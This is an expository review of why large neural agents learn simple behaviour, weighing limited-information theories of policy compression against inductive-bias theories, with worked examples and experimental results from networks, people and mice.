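# Why large neural agents learn simple behaviour: limited capacity or a built-in preference for simplicity

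## What counts as simple behaviour, and why spare capacity makes it puzzling

A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers can represent very complicated behaviour, but the behaviour it learns is often much simpler. Researchers explain this gap in two main ways. The limited-information explanation, which comes from psychology and information theory, holds that an agent that can use only so much information must leave out detail, which makes its behaviour simple. The inductive-bias explanation, which comes from the study of deep learning, holds that the structure of neural networks and the usual way of training them favour simple functions even when there is capacity to spare. "Simple" and "capacity" each have several meanings in this literature, so both need to be defined before the explanations can be compared.

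### Agents, policies and training

An agent is anything that observes a situation, called the state, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose an action in each state. A language model is an agent whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next word. An image classifier is also an agent, with a picture as the state and a label as the action. We include classifiers because much of the evidence on simplicity in neural networks comes from them.

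A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the units after it. They determine the policy, and each setting of them computes one function from inputs to outputs. Training searches for a good setting, usually by gradient descent, which measures the network's error on a set of examples and repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes the design of the network, which fixes the class of functions it can compute, from the training procedure, which selects one function from that class. The selected function is useful in practice only if it generalises, meaning it also gives good answers on inputs outside the training set.

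Many functions fit the same training examples but differ on other inputs, so the examples alone cannot determine which one a learner ends up with. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the data. It can be a restriction, such as allowing only straight lines, or a preference that rules nothing out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The curve can bend in almost any way, but if the data lie on a straight line, the procedure returns a straight line, because it fits as well as any more complex curve and has a lower penalty. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias of this kind, towards functions that are simple by some stated measure.

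A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data. This depends on the task and dataset, so the same network can be overparameterised for ten thousand pictures but not for a billion. Wilson notes that large language models are often not overparameterised.

### The random-label experiment

The puzzle became widely known through an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. The random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can get them right only by memorising them.

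The networks did this almost perfectly. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three of them trained without regularisers, which are techniques meant to discourage memorisation, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
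| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that carried over to new images. Memorising the random labels was not difficult, since Zhang and colleagues left the training settings unchanged and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still reproduced 95.20% of the random labels.

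Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples, where each example consists of d numbers. For 50,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, and the networks in the table have 13 to 17 times as many. A random labelling of 50,000 images among ten classes contains about 166,000 bits, so the Inception network stored roughly a tenth of a bit per weight to memorise it.

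This is puzzling because the classical account of generalisation relies on limited flexibility. A learner that can express only a few functions cannot fit arbitrary data, so when it does fit, that is evidence it will also do well on new data. The networks in the table are too flexible for this account. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random labels also rule out the possibility that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the network could express. If it did, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels and the training error would have been high, but it was close to zero. The ability to fit is the same in both runs, so it cannot explain why one of them ends in a function that works on new images.

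Regularisers help, but they do not explain it either. The Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the CIFAR10 test set with weight decay and random image cropping, and 85.75% without them. Switching off all regularisers reduced accuracy much more on ImageNet, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would give 0.1%.

In the table, the plain network has slightly more weights than the Inception network and fits both sets of labels just as well, yet it scores 33 points lower on the test set when trained on true labels. The two networks evidently learned very different functions, so part of the preference for simplicity seems to come from the design of the network. Researchers still dispute how much comes from the design and how much from gradient descent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the bias of gradient descent as the prevailing explanation.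 The rival volume hypothesis is that weight settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data.

This experiment measures accuracy on new images, and simplicity is only a proposed explanation of that accuracy. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson replies that such a measure, compressibility, has existed for decades. By this measure, a trained network is simple if a short file can reproduce the function it computes. Wilson also reproduces the main effect without a neural network. A 150th-order polynomial with the penalty described above fits structured data sensibly and can still pass through every point of pure noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation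 without an extra assumption about the data. The two positions are compatible, because compressibility is a precise measure and a preference for compressible functions helps when the true pattern is also compressible.

### Three information budgets

According to the limited-information explanation, agents are simple because some quantity of information is tightly limited. At least three different quantities fit this description, all measured in bits.

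The entropy H(X) of an uncertain quantity X is the average number of bits needed to record its value. The mutual information between X and Y is how much knowing Y reduces the entropy of X. It is given by I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once Y is known, and it is zero when X and Y are unrelated.

One budget limits the information about the state that goes into each decision. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, measure it by policy complexity, the mutual information between states and actions:

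I(S;A) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / P(a)]

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in that state, and P(a) is how often it takes action a overall. An agent that behaves the same way in every state has a policy complexity of zero. Liu and Gershman (2025) point out in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* that N actions allow a policy complexity of at most log₂ N bits. In this framework, an agent's policy complexity cannot exceed its capacity limit C, so the agent has to give up some reward if the most rewarding policy is over the limit.

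The weights can also hold only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) define a learner's capacity as the most information about its training data that the trained network can retain, across all possible datasets. They estimate it by training on random strings, which have no pattern to generalise from, so anything the network learns about them must be memorised. Their estimate for GPT-type language models is about 3.6 bits per weight. The random labels used in 2016 are now also used to measure capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports an experiment that trains small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on randomly labelled data until they can hold no more.

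The training signal also limits what a network can learn about a task, however large the network is. How much information the signal supplies depends heavily on the training method. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares two methods. In supervised learning, the network sees the correct text and receives information in proportion to the text's length. In common forms of reinforcement learning, it receives a score for a whole attempt, which supplies a roughly constant number of bits even if the attempt runs to thousands of words.

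These budgets are measured in bits per decision, bits per network and bits per course of training, and an agent can nearly exhaust one while barely using another. Gershman and Lai's version of the limited-information explanation is about bits per decision. For large networks, the explanation can also be about storage, if the weights are too few to hold a complicated rule, or about the training signal, if the feedback contains too little information to specify one. The inductive-bias explanation does not depend on any of these limits. It applies where there is room to spare, because a preference among functions can make a difference only when several functions fit.

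### Sixteen states and three policies

A small example shows how far these quantities can come apart. Suppose an agent faces sixteen equally likely states, written as four binary digits from 0000 to 1111, and can go left or right. Consider three policies:

- go right when the first digit is 1;
- go right when the number of 1s is odd (the parity of the four digits);
- go right in eight states chosen by lottery and left in the other eight, according to a written table.

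All three policies are deterministic and move right in exactly half of the states. In the formula above, the chosen action has π(a|s) = 1 and P(a) = 1/2, so the logarithm is log₂ 2 = 1 in every state. Each policy therefore has a complexity of 1 bit.

The arbitrary table needs longer instructions than the other two policies, which have short rules. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight states out of sixteen, so it takes log₂ 12,870, or about 13.7 bits, to specify the table. The difference grows quickly with the number of digits. With twenty digits there are 1,048,576 states, and an arbitrary half-and-half table takes more than a million bits to specify. The first-digit and parity rules are hardly any longer than before, and the policy complexity of all three is still 1 bit.

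Gershman and Lai describe policy complexity as the amount of memory required to specify a policy, and give a look-up table as an example of a policy that needs a lot of it. This description needs care, because policy complexity measures the information that passes from state to action at each decision, not the information needed to write the rule down. In the sixteen-state example, a look-up table passes no more information per decision than a rule that reads one digit.

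A tighter limit on bits per decision does not favour the shorter rule either. Suppose that one of the three policies earns the reward and that the agent may use only half a bit per decision. At best, the agent then takes the rewarded action about 89% of the time in every state, whichever policy is rewarded. The limit makes the agent less reliable, but it does not push it from the table towards a rule. Something else has to do that, such as a limit on storage or a preference for short rules.

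The length of a rule depends on the language in which it is written. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a function in a stated code. The first-digit rule and the parity rule are two of the 12,870 tables, and in a code that simply numbers the tables, each takes 13.7 bits, like all the others. They are short only in a language that can refer to digits and count them. More generally, Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that one can always replace an encoding that makes a function short with one that makes it long. The usual remedy is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function in a fixed programming language. No procedure can compute it exactly, so researchers estimate it with compression software or use other measures.

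The number of adjustable parameters does not reliably measure how many patterns a model can fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter α but can match any pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points.

Parity is the case where two reasonable measures of simplicity give conflicting results. Average sensitivity is the number of digits that would alter the action if changed individually, averaged over all states. It is 1 for the first-digit rule and 4, the maximum, for parity, because changing any one digit switches between odd and even. For a random table that assigns each action to half the states, it is about 2.1 on average.

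| Policy | Policy complexity | Rule | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 bit | short | 1 |
| Parity | 1 bit | short | 4 |
| Arbitrary table | 1 bit | about 13.7 bits | about 2.1 |

Parity has a short rule, like the first-digit policy, but by sensitivity it is more complex than a typical table with no pattern. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, explain that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but a function of low Kolmogorov complexity, such as parity, can have high sensitivity.

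The disagreement matters in practice because transformers have difficulty learning parity, which *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) describes as a consistent finding. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that no single-layer transformer can compute parity for all input lengths. The average sensitivity of any function such a network computes grows little faster than the square root of the input length, while the average sensitivity of parity equals the input length. Two layers are enough, so this limit doesn't prevent large models from computing parity. But the result shows that a function can be short to state in English and still be hard for a particular kind of network, so a claim that networks prefer simple functions means little unless it specifies the measure of simplicity.

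The same calculation applies to the random-label experiment. CIFAR10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that labels every training image correctly has a policy complexity of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on those images. A network that has memorised random labels has practically the same policy complexity, so this measure cannot distinguish it from a network that has learned to recognise what the images show.

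### Simple and predictable

Simplicity and predictability can each occur without the other, although people often equate them. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every state follows a very short rule and has zero policy complexity, yet nobody can predict its next action better than half the time. Liu and Gershman accordingly count random action as low in complexity. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* compares a policy with 3 bits of complexity, which concentrates on a few actions in a given state, with a policy with 1 bit, which spreads its choices widely and is therefore harder to predict.

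The arbitrary table is the reverse case, because it has no short rule behind it, yet anyone with a copy can predict every action with certainty. An observer without a copy who has seen the agent in eight of the sixteen states has little basis for guessing its actions in the other eight, whereas a few observations are enough to suggest the first-digit rule. Prediction in new situations depends on a short rule and little randomness, and policy complexity does not guarantee either.

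### A test for the two explanations

The two explanations predict different results when capacity increases. If limited capacity keeps behaviour simple, raising the limit should allow more complex behaviour, at least as long as the added complexity earns more reward. If a built-in preference for simple functions is the cause, the extra capacity should stay largely unused. These predictions are hard to test cleanly because adding weights increases storage but can also change the inductive bias. Wilson argues that larger networks often have a stronger preference for compressible functions. A fair test of whether more capacity makes an agent's behaviour more complex has to hold the task, data and training procedure fixed, specify which kind of capacity is increased, and use a measure of complexity chosen in advance.

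## The view that agents are simple because information is limited

The limit on bits per decision has a more developed theory than the limits on storage or on the training signal. Its main claim is that an agent that cannot take in everything about its situation does best with a policy that ignores part of it. On this view, a well-trained agent will have a simple policy for as long as the limit applies. Psychologists call this response policy compression, in which the agent gives up some reward for a policy that depends less on the state.

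*Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) gives the example of a doctor. Fitting each prescription to the patient's full history would give the best results but takes a lot of effort, so doctors often prescribe treatments that work reasonably well for most people, even if they are ideal for nobody.

### Policies as communication channels

The mathematics comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with channels whose capacity is too small to carry a message exactly. For each number of bits the channel can carry, the theory gives the smallest average error that any coding scheme can achieve. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, treat a policy as a limited channel. The state is the input, the action is the output, and the policy complexity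 I(S;A) is the amount of information transmitted. Reward replaces accuracy as the measure of performance. They credit the original framework to Naftali Tishby and collaborators.

Economists arrived at a closely related rule by studying attention. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* considers people who can investigate their options before choosing, when doing so takes effort. Their best strategy is to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the options' true payoffs and on their own prior beliefs.

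### The best policy under a cap

Let Q(s,a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The average reward of a policy is

V = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

and the agent has to make V as large as possible while keeping I(S;A) at or below its capacity C. The standard method is to maximise βV − I(S;A) instead, where β is a positive number that sets how much reward counts relative to information. Each capacity C has a matching β, and a larger capacity means a larger β.

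A small increase in π(a|s) changes βV at the rate βP(s)Q(s,a), and it changes I(S;A) at the rate P(s) ln[π(a|s)/P(a)]. At the optimum, the difference between these two rates must be the same for every action the agent uses in that state. Otherwise it could gain by moving some probability from one action to another. Dividing by P(s) and rearranging gives

ln π(a|s) = ln P(a) + βQ(s,a) + a constant for each state

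and therefore

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp[βQ(s,a)]

where the sign ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to one in each state.

The factor exp[βQ(s,a)] depends on the state and favours the actions with the highest reward there. The factor P(a) is how often the agent takes the action across all states, so it is the same in every state and favours common actions. Differences in reward outweigh differences in P(a) when β is large, but when β is close to zero the agent's choices depend almost entirely on P(a).

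The head start produces habit-like repetition, which psychologists call perseveration. Taking action a in state s uses ln[π(a|s)/P(a)] of information, so an action needs little information if the agent would probably have taken it anyway. An agent limited to a few bits therefore falls back on its usual action, even in some states where another action has a higher reward. P(a) is the average of π(a|s) over the states, so it also depends on the policy. In practice, researchers start from an arbitrary policy and update π(a|s) and P(a) in turn until neither changes, a procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

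The softmax rule, the usual rule for random choice in reinforcement learning, has the factor exp[βQ(s,a)] but not P(a). As β falls, a softmax agent becomes equally likely to take any action, whereas a compressing agent returns to its habits. Liu and Gershman draw a similar contrast with methods that penalise departures from a fixed default, such as the KL penalties used in training language models. In policy compression, the default comes from the agent's own past behaviour and changes as the agent learns.

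### Two states and two actions

Suppose an agent meets a common state 80% of the time and a rare state 20% of the time. It has two actions, one matching each state, and earns a reward of 1 for the matching action and 0 otherwise. It can earn 0.8 on average without looking at the state, by always taking the action that matches the common state.

Write x for exp(β) and p for the overall frequency of the common action. According to the formula, the odds of the common action are px to (1 − p) in the common state and p to (1 − p)x in the rare one. The two states together must reproduce the frequency p, which gives

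p = (0.8x − 0.2) / (x − 1)

At x = 4 this equals 1. For any β below ln 4, the best policy is therefore to take the common action every time and ignore the state. The slope of the curve that relates the best possible reward to policy complexity is 1/β, which at β = ln 4 equals half a unit of reward per bit. Even the first small amount of information about the state raises reward by no more than this rate, so an agent that faces a penalty above 0.5 per bit should use none. An agent with a fixed limit on information and no penalty would use all the information the limit allows.

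At β = ln 9, p is 0.875, so the odds of the common action from habit alone are 7 to 1. In the common state, reward multiplies these odds by 9, to 63 to 1, or a probability of 98%. In the rare state, reward divides them by 9, to 7 to 9, so the agent still takes the common action 44% of the time, although it is never rewarded there.

This policy earns 0.9 and uses 0.25 bits per decision. A softmax agent with the same β takes the right action 90% of the time in each state, so it also earns 0.9 but uses 0.36 bits. The compressing agent makes most of its mistakes in the rare state, where accuracy requires the most information per unit of reward, so it gets the same reward with about 30% fewer bits.

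Economists find the same threshold when they vary how probable a state is. In *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), a decision-maker chooses between two actions with symmetric payoffs as one state becomes more probable. Past a certain probability, the decision-maker considers only one action and gathers no information.

### Evidence from people and mice

Lai and Gershman designed three tasks to test for the P(a) term. They recruited 200 people online, who learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a reward for each of three images. Each task compared a control condition with one where compression should appear.

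In the first task, one image appeared three times as often as each other image, so its key became the most frequent one. In the second, two of the images had two correct keys each, and one key was correct for all three images. In the third, two images shared a correct key, and people had one second to respond instead of two. The table gives the change from the control condition as Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

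| Task | Policy complexity | Average reward | Preference for the frequent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image more common | no clear change | higher, 0.34 | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| One key correct for every image | lower, 0.20 | higher, 0.89 | 0.31 and 0.34 |
| Less time to respond | lower, 0.50 | lower, 0.49 | 0.32 |

For the first two tasks, the last column compares keys that gave equal reward, for the two images that offered such a choice. For the third task, it gives the increase in wrong presses of the frequent key under time pressure. Lai and Gershman compared these results with a softmax model and with one that adds a separate working memory. Neither rival model produces a preference between equally rewarded keys.

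Under time pressure, people pressed the frequent key more often for the image where it was wrong, but did not press the less frequent key more often for the other two images. The policy compression formula produces this pattern, whereas general carelessness should have increased wrong presses for all three images.

In the second task, people also compressed their policies only partly. Pressing the shared key every time would have earned the full reward with a policy complexity of zero, but their policy complexity fell only slightly and they showed only a moderate preference for that key. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that most participants earned less than the best possible reward for their level of complexity, and that motor habits or other kinds of repetition may have contributed.

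Liu and Gershman tested the theory with more actions, using data from 75 people who saw six images and had seven keys. Six of the keys each gave a reward of 1 for one image and a loss of 0.18 for the others, while a safe key always gave 0.2. The time limit was half a second, one second or two seconds. An agent that ignored the image would do best to press the safe key every time, so people should press it more often under shorter limits, and they did. With more time, people used more complex policies and earned more. Response time rose by about 0.27 seconds for each additional bit of complexity.

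When there are many actions, an agent can also simplify by considering only a few of them. In simulations with 16 states and 32 actions, Liu and Gershman found that choosing those few by their average value across all states works well when policy complexity is low. In the experiment, people who used more distinct keys also tended to have more complex policies, with a correlation of 0.67. But 13 of the 75 participants earned less than they would have by pressing the safe key every time. Their policies used six or seven keys despite having low complexity, which is a poor strategy. Liu and Gershman suspect that these participants had learned the rewards inaccurately, which the theory does not cover.

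These experiments leave open whether people have a fixed capacity or decide how much effort to make. Liu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 468 people in total. People used more complex policies when there were longer pauses between trials, when there were more images to tell apart, and when a correct answer could pay 2.5 cents instead of 0.025 cents. A fixed cap that was always in force would have kept policy complexity constant across these conditions.

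Part of this adjustment comes from the value of time. When there is no pause between trials, quick and simple decisions can earn more per minute than slow, accurate ones. Liu and colleagues allowed for this and still found that people's policies were less complex than the ones that would have earned the most. The model that fitted best in all four experiments penalized each extra bit of policy complexity more than the last. In the low-pay condition, less than one cent was at stake in total, yet people still attended to the images. To explain this, Liu and colleagues added the assumption that people also value being right.

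In people, then, the limit is more like a difficulty that grows with complexity than a fixed maximum, and higher rewards can lead people to use a more complex policy. A brain certainly has some maximum, but these participants had not reached it, since the complexity of their policies was still increasing between six and seven images.

Some evidence also comes from animals. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, five mice turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. Over 55 sessions, they typically earned about 3% less reward than the best possible for their policy complexity. Their dopamine neurons also responded less to a reward when the action that earned it was more specific to the state. One would expect this if the brain subtracts an information penalty from the reward when it learns.

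*Policy compression* (Lai, 2024) extends the theory to sequences of actions. People often group actions that regularly follow one another and carry them out as a unit. Once the agent has begun the first action, that action helps to determine the next, so the agent needs less information from the state and loses no reward.

### Artificial agents with a price on information

In artificial agents, the designer usually adds the limit on information. The training procedure subtracts a penalty from the reward for each bit of information the policy uses, and the designer chooses the size of that penalty. Gershman's β multiplies the reward, so a larger β allows a more complex policy. Several engineering papers instead use β for the penalty per bit, so a larger β makes the policy simpler.

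In *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*, Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) added a penalty on I(S;A), the mutual information between states and actions, to a deep reinforcement learning method for controlling simulated robots. They compared it with a standard method that rewards randomness in the agent's actions, and with a version of their own in which the penalty falls during training. They trained agents to control a four-legged walker and to balance a double pendulum, then changed the friction, body mass, applied force and gravity by up to 10%. Agents trained with a constant penalty kept more of their performance than the others, and the advantage was clearer for the walker. The comparison used only eight walker agents and twenty pendulum agents for each method.

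An agent can also save information over time. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, used a network that turns each observation into an internal representation z and a second network that predicts the next z from the current z and the action. The reward becomes

r + λ [log m(z′|z,a) − log φ(z′|s′)]

where λ is the price per unit of information, φ(z′|s′) is the probability that the first network assigns to the new representation after seeing the new state, and m(z′|z,a) is the probability that the prediction gave it. The agent therefore pays only for information that it could not have predicted. It can reduce the bill by predicting better, or by staying in situations that are easy to predict.

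On a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, this method achieved a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the best competing way of limiting information and about 530 for the others. In a driving simulation that rewarded speed, agents with a tight limit overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front. The agent used more bits per observation within 15 metres of another car, so staying more than 30 metres away reduced the information it used.

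Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent that uses little information can perform almost as well without observations. If it uses C units of information per episode and then has to act on its predictions alone, its expected return falls by at most √(C/2) times the highest possible return. The guarantee is useful only for small C, since at C = 2 it already allows a loss as large as the highest possible return. In experiments, the compressed agents coped better with missing observations, heavier bodies and slippery ground. Eysenbach and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that policies that use few bits often get a lower return on the task they were trained for.

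In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) add a similar penalty to a much simpler learner, which stores its values in a table instead of a neural network. Their agents crossed small grids with holes or a cliff to avoid. Each agent keeps a running average of how often it takes each action, and the penalty applies whenever its choice in a particular state departs from that average. Increasing the penalty made policies simpler and lowered their return. The remaining complexity was concentrated near the goal, the holes and the path along the cliff, where mistakes do the most harm.

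Wu and Sims report that a higher penalty on information also gives faster reactions, but they did not measure reaction times. They define reaction time as a constant plus the amount of information the agent uses in the current state, so the result follows from the definition. Their adaptation experiment is more informative. Each agent went through a series of 20 grids, with 100 attempts at each. With a low penalty, performance dropped sharply after every change of grid but recovered to a high level. With a high penalty, performance dropped less but also ended up lower. Wu and Sims point out that some of the smoother adaptation was only slow learning, because an agent that is still improving when the grid changes has less performance to lose.

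### Limits in an ordinary network

The main objection to the limited-information view of large networks is that ordinary training has no penalty for using information and no obvious cap on bits per decision. The method of Malloy and colleagues reduces to standard reinforcement learning when its information penalty is set to zero. In the work of Eysenbach and colleagues, a policy with no information limit used all 50 components of its internal representation, while one limited to 0.3 bits used two. Wu and Sims found the most state-dependent behaviour when the penalty was zero. If an internal limit had been keeping the agents' behaviour simple, removing the imposed penalty or limit should have made little difference.

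Some common training methods do include a related penalty. Malloy and colleagues show that rewarding randomness is equivalent to penalising departures from a policy that takes every action equally often. This penalty makes behaviour depend less on the state, but it pushes the agent towards random actions rather than habitual ones.

Malloy and colleagues also answer the main objection by arguing that every physical system can transmit information only at a finite rate. That is true of any network, but the limit affects behaviour only if it is lower than the rate the best policy needs. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 words and word fragments, no policy can need more than log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits per decision. Defenders of the view can argue that a network's width, its context or the amount of computation it does per step might impose a tighter limit.

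Width is how many numbers the network passes from one layer to the next. Suppose it passes 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all. The network cannot use all of that capacity, because nearby values often have practically the same effect. But the usable share would have to fall below about one part in 4,000 to be too small for a 16.6-bit choice. Width is a more serious limit in the earlier layers, which have to preserve many facts before the network has computed which ones matter. It can also be decisive in a very small network.

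A language model's context is the text it can take into account, and text outside the context cannot affect the next word. This limits which information the model can reach, not how many bits it can use. A context of 100,000 words and word fragments can hold up to 1.66 million bits, but the model cannot recover a single yes or no from before the context starts, even if the right answer depends on it.

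A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute per step. This limit can also rule out a policy that needs very little information. For example, parity needs only 1 bit per decision, but a single-layer transformer could not compute it at every input length even if it were allowed more bits.

All three limits are real, and they can produce behaviour that looks like policy compression. A network that cannot access or work out the relevant fact will often do best to give the most common answer. But the cause is then one inaccessible fact, and the network may have thousands of bits to spare for other purposes. Repetition in a language model, for instance, would not by itself be evidence of a cap on bits per decision. For large networks, the case for such a cap is weak unless someone can show that the cap is lower than what the task requires.

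### Large budgets and simple tasks

The theory also describes what happens when information is plentiful. The table follows the two-state example as β increases.

| exp(β) | Common action in common state | Common action in rare state | Policy complexity | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 0.80 |
| 9 | 98.4% | 43.8% | 0.25 bits | 0.90 |
| 19 | 99.0% | 20.8% | 0.44 bits | 0.95 |
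| 99 | 99.8% | 4.0% | 0.64 bits | 0.99 |
| 999 | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.71 bits | 0.999 |
| no limit | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits | 1.00 |

Policy complexity levels off at 0.72 bits. It could reach a full bit only if the agent used the two actions equally often, and in this task one of them is best 80% of the time. In general, when every state has a single best action, policy complexity levels off at the entropy of that action across states. Lai and Gershman find that once capacity reaches this level, the habit effect disappears and the compressing agent behaves like an ordinary one.

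An agent with a policy complexity of 0.72 bits in this task might therefore have a capacity of 0.72 bits or a million bits. Its policy is simple because the task is simple, and extra capacity would not change it. Low policy complexity is evidence of limited information only if the agent is also losing reward that a more complex policy would earn. The agent's errors should also follow the pattern in the table, with the agent taking common actions in rare states where those actions earn no reward.

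When capacity is ample and there is no penalty on information, the theory does not predict which of several policies that earn the full reward an agent will learn. In the second of Lai and Gershman's tasks, for example, a person could press the shared key for every image or use a different correct key for some of them. Malloy and colleagues note that even a small penalty on information selects the policy with the lowest complexity in such a case. But a penalty would not separate the short rules from the arbitrary table in the sixteen-state example, because it compares policies by I(S;A), which was the same for all of them. If a large network with capacity to spare still tends to learn the short rule, the tendency must come from somewhere else, such as the way its weights determine the function it computes.

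## The view that most settings of a large network compute simple functions

Training adjusts a network's weights, but the network's behaviour depends on the function those weights compute. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more than others. Some researchers argue that simple functions have by far the most. If they are right, training that stops at a more or less arbitrary setting that fits the data will usually arrive at a simple function, however much spare capacity the network has. The volume hypothesis is based on the same idea.

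Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave the argument its usual form in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They studied the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Choosing the weights at random produces each function f with some probability P(f). Researchers call P(f) the prior because it describes the network before it has seen any data.

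### A small network inside a large one

A common type of unit, the ReLU, adds its weighted inputs and a constant offset, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the offset is negative enough, the unit outputs zero on every input, and its outgoing weights have no effect.

A network with 1,000 ReLUs per layer can compute the same function as a small network with ten per layer if ten units in each layer copy the small network and the other 990 stay switched off. The large network has a million connections between one layer and the next, and most of them can have any value without changing the function.

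| Connections | Number | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Between copying units | 100 | close to the small network's weights |
| From copying units to spare units | 9,900 | close to zero |
| From spare units to copying units | 9,900 | any |
| Between spare units | 980,100 | any |

Only 1% of the weights in each layer have to take particular values. That is 10,000 weights, the width of the small network times the width of the large one.

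Suppose that each of these weights must fall in a window covering a thousandth of its range. A large network with ten layers has about 100,000 such weights, including the offsets, so a random setting falls in all the windows with a probability of about 10^(−300,000). A function that needed all of the network's roughly 9 million weights to fall in such windows would be far less likely, with a probability of about 10^(−27,000,000).

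This argument gives only a lower limit on the number of settings that compute the simple function, since other settings may compute it too. It does not prove that complicated functions have few settings. The evidence for that comes mainly from sampling.

### Sampling Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(f) for a network small enough to sample thoroughly. It takes seven binary digits as input, has two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and outputs one binary digit. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones. The network can express almost all of the 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

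Some functions came up many times, although a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if every function were equally likely. The probabilities followed Zipf's law, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89. If the law holds all the way down the ranking, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion samples can show only about the first ten of these orders directly. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

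To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv compression, which cuts a string into pieces, fewer if the string repeats itself. They wrote each function as its list of 128 outputs, counted the pieces reading forwards and backwards, and multiplied the average by log₂ 128, which is 7. A list with twelve pieces scores 84, and they gave a list of identical outputs a score of 7. Only functions with low scores came up often. The score depends on the order of the inputs in the list, but the pattern was similar with other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and two measures of sensitivity.

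A result from algorithmic information theory, the field that studies description length, predicts this pattern:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The result applies to many kinds of map, provided that the map has a short description and many more inputs than outputs. Neural networks qualify because a short program can read a list of weights and compute the outputs. The result shows that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple, but it does not prove that a network favours any functions.

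Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, examined how steeply P(f), the probability that random weights compute a function f, must fall with the function's complexity K to offset the growing number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. They found a nearly flat distribution over complexity in networks with ordinary initial weights.

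The claim that most settings compute simple functions is therefore a little too strong for these networks. Their functions are simple compared with a function picked at random, which is almost certainly complex, but many settings still compute complex functions. This helps explain how a network with a strong preference for simplicity can still learn a complex function when the data require it.

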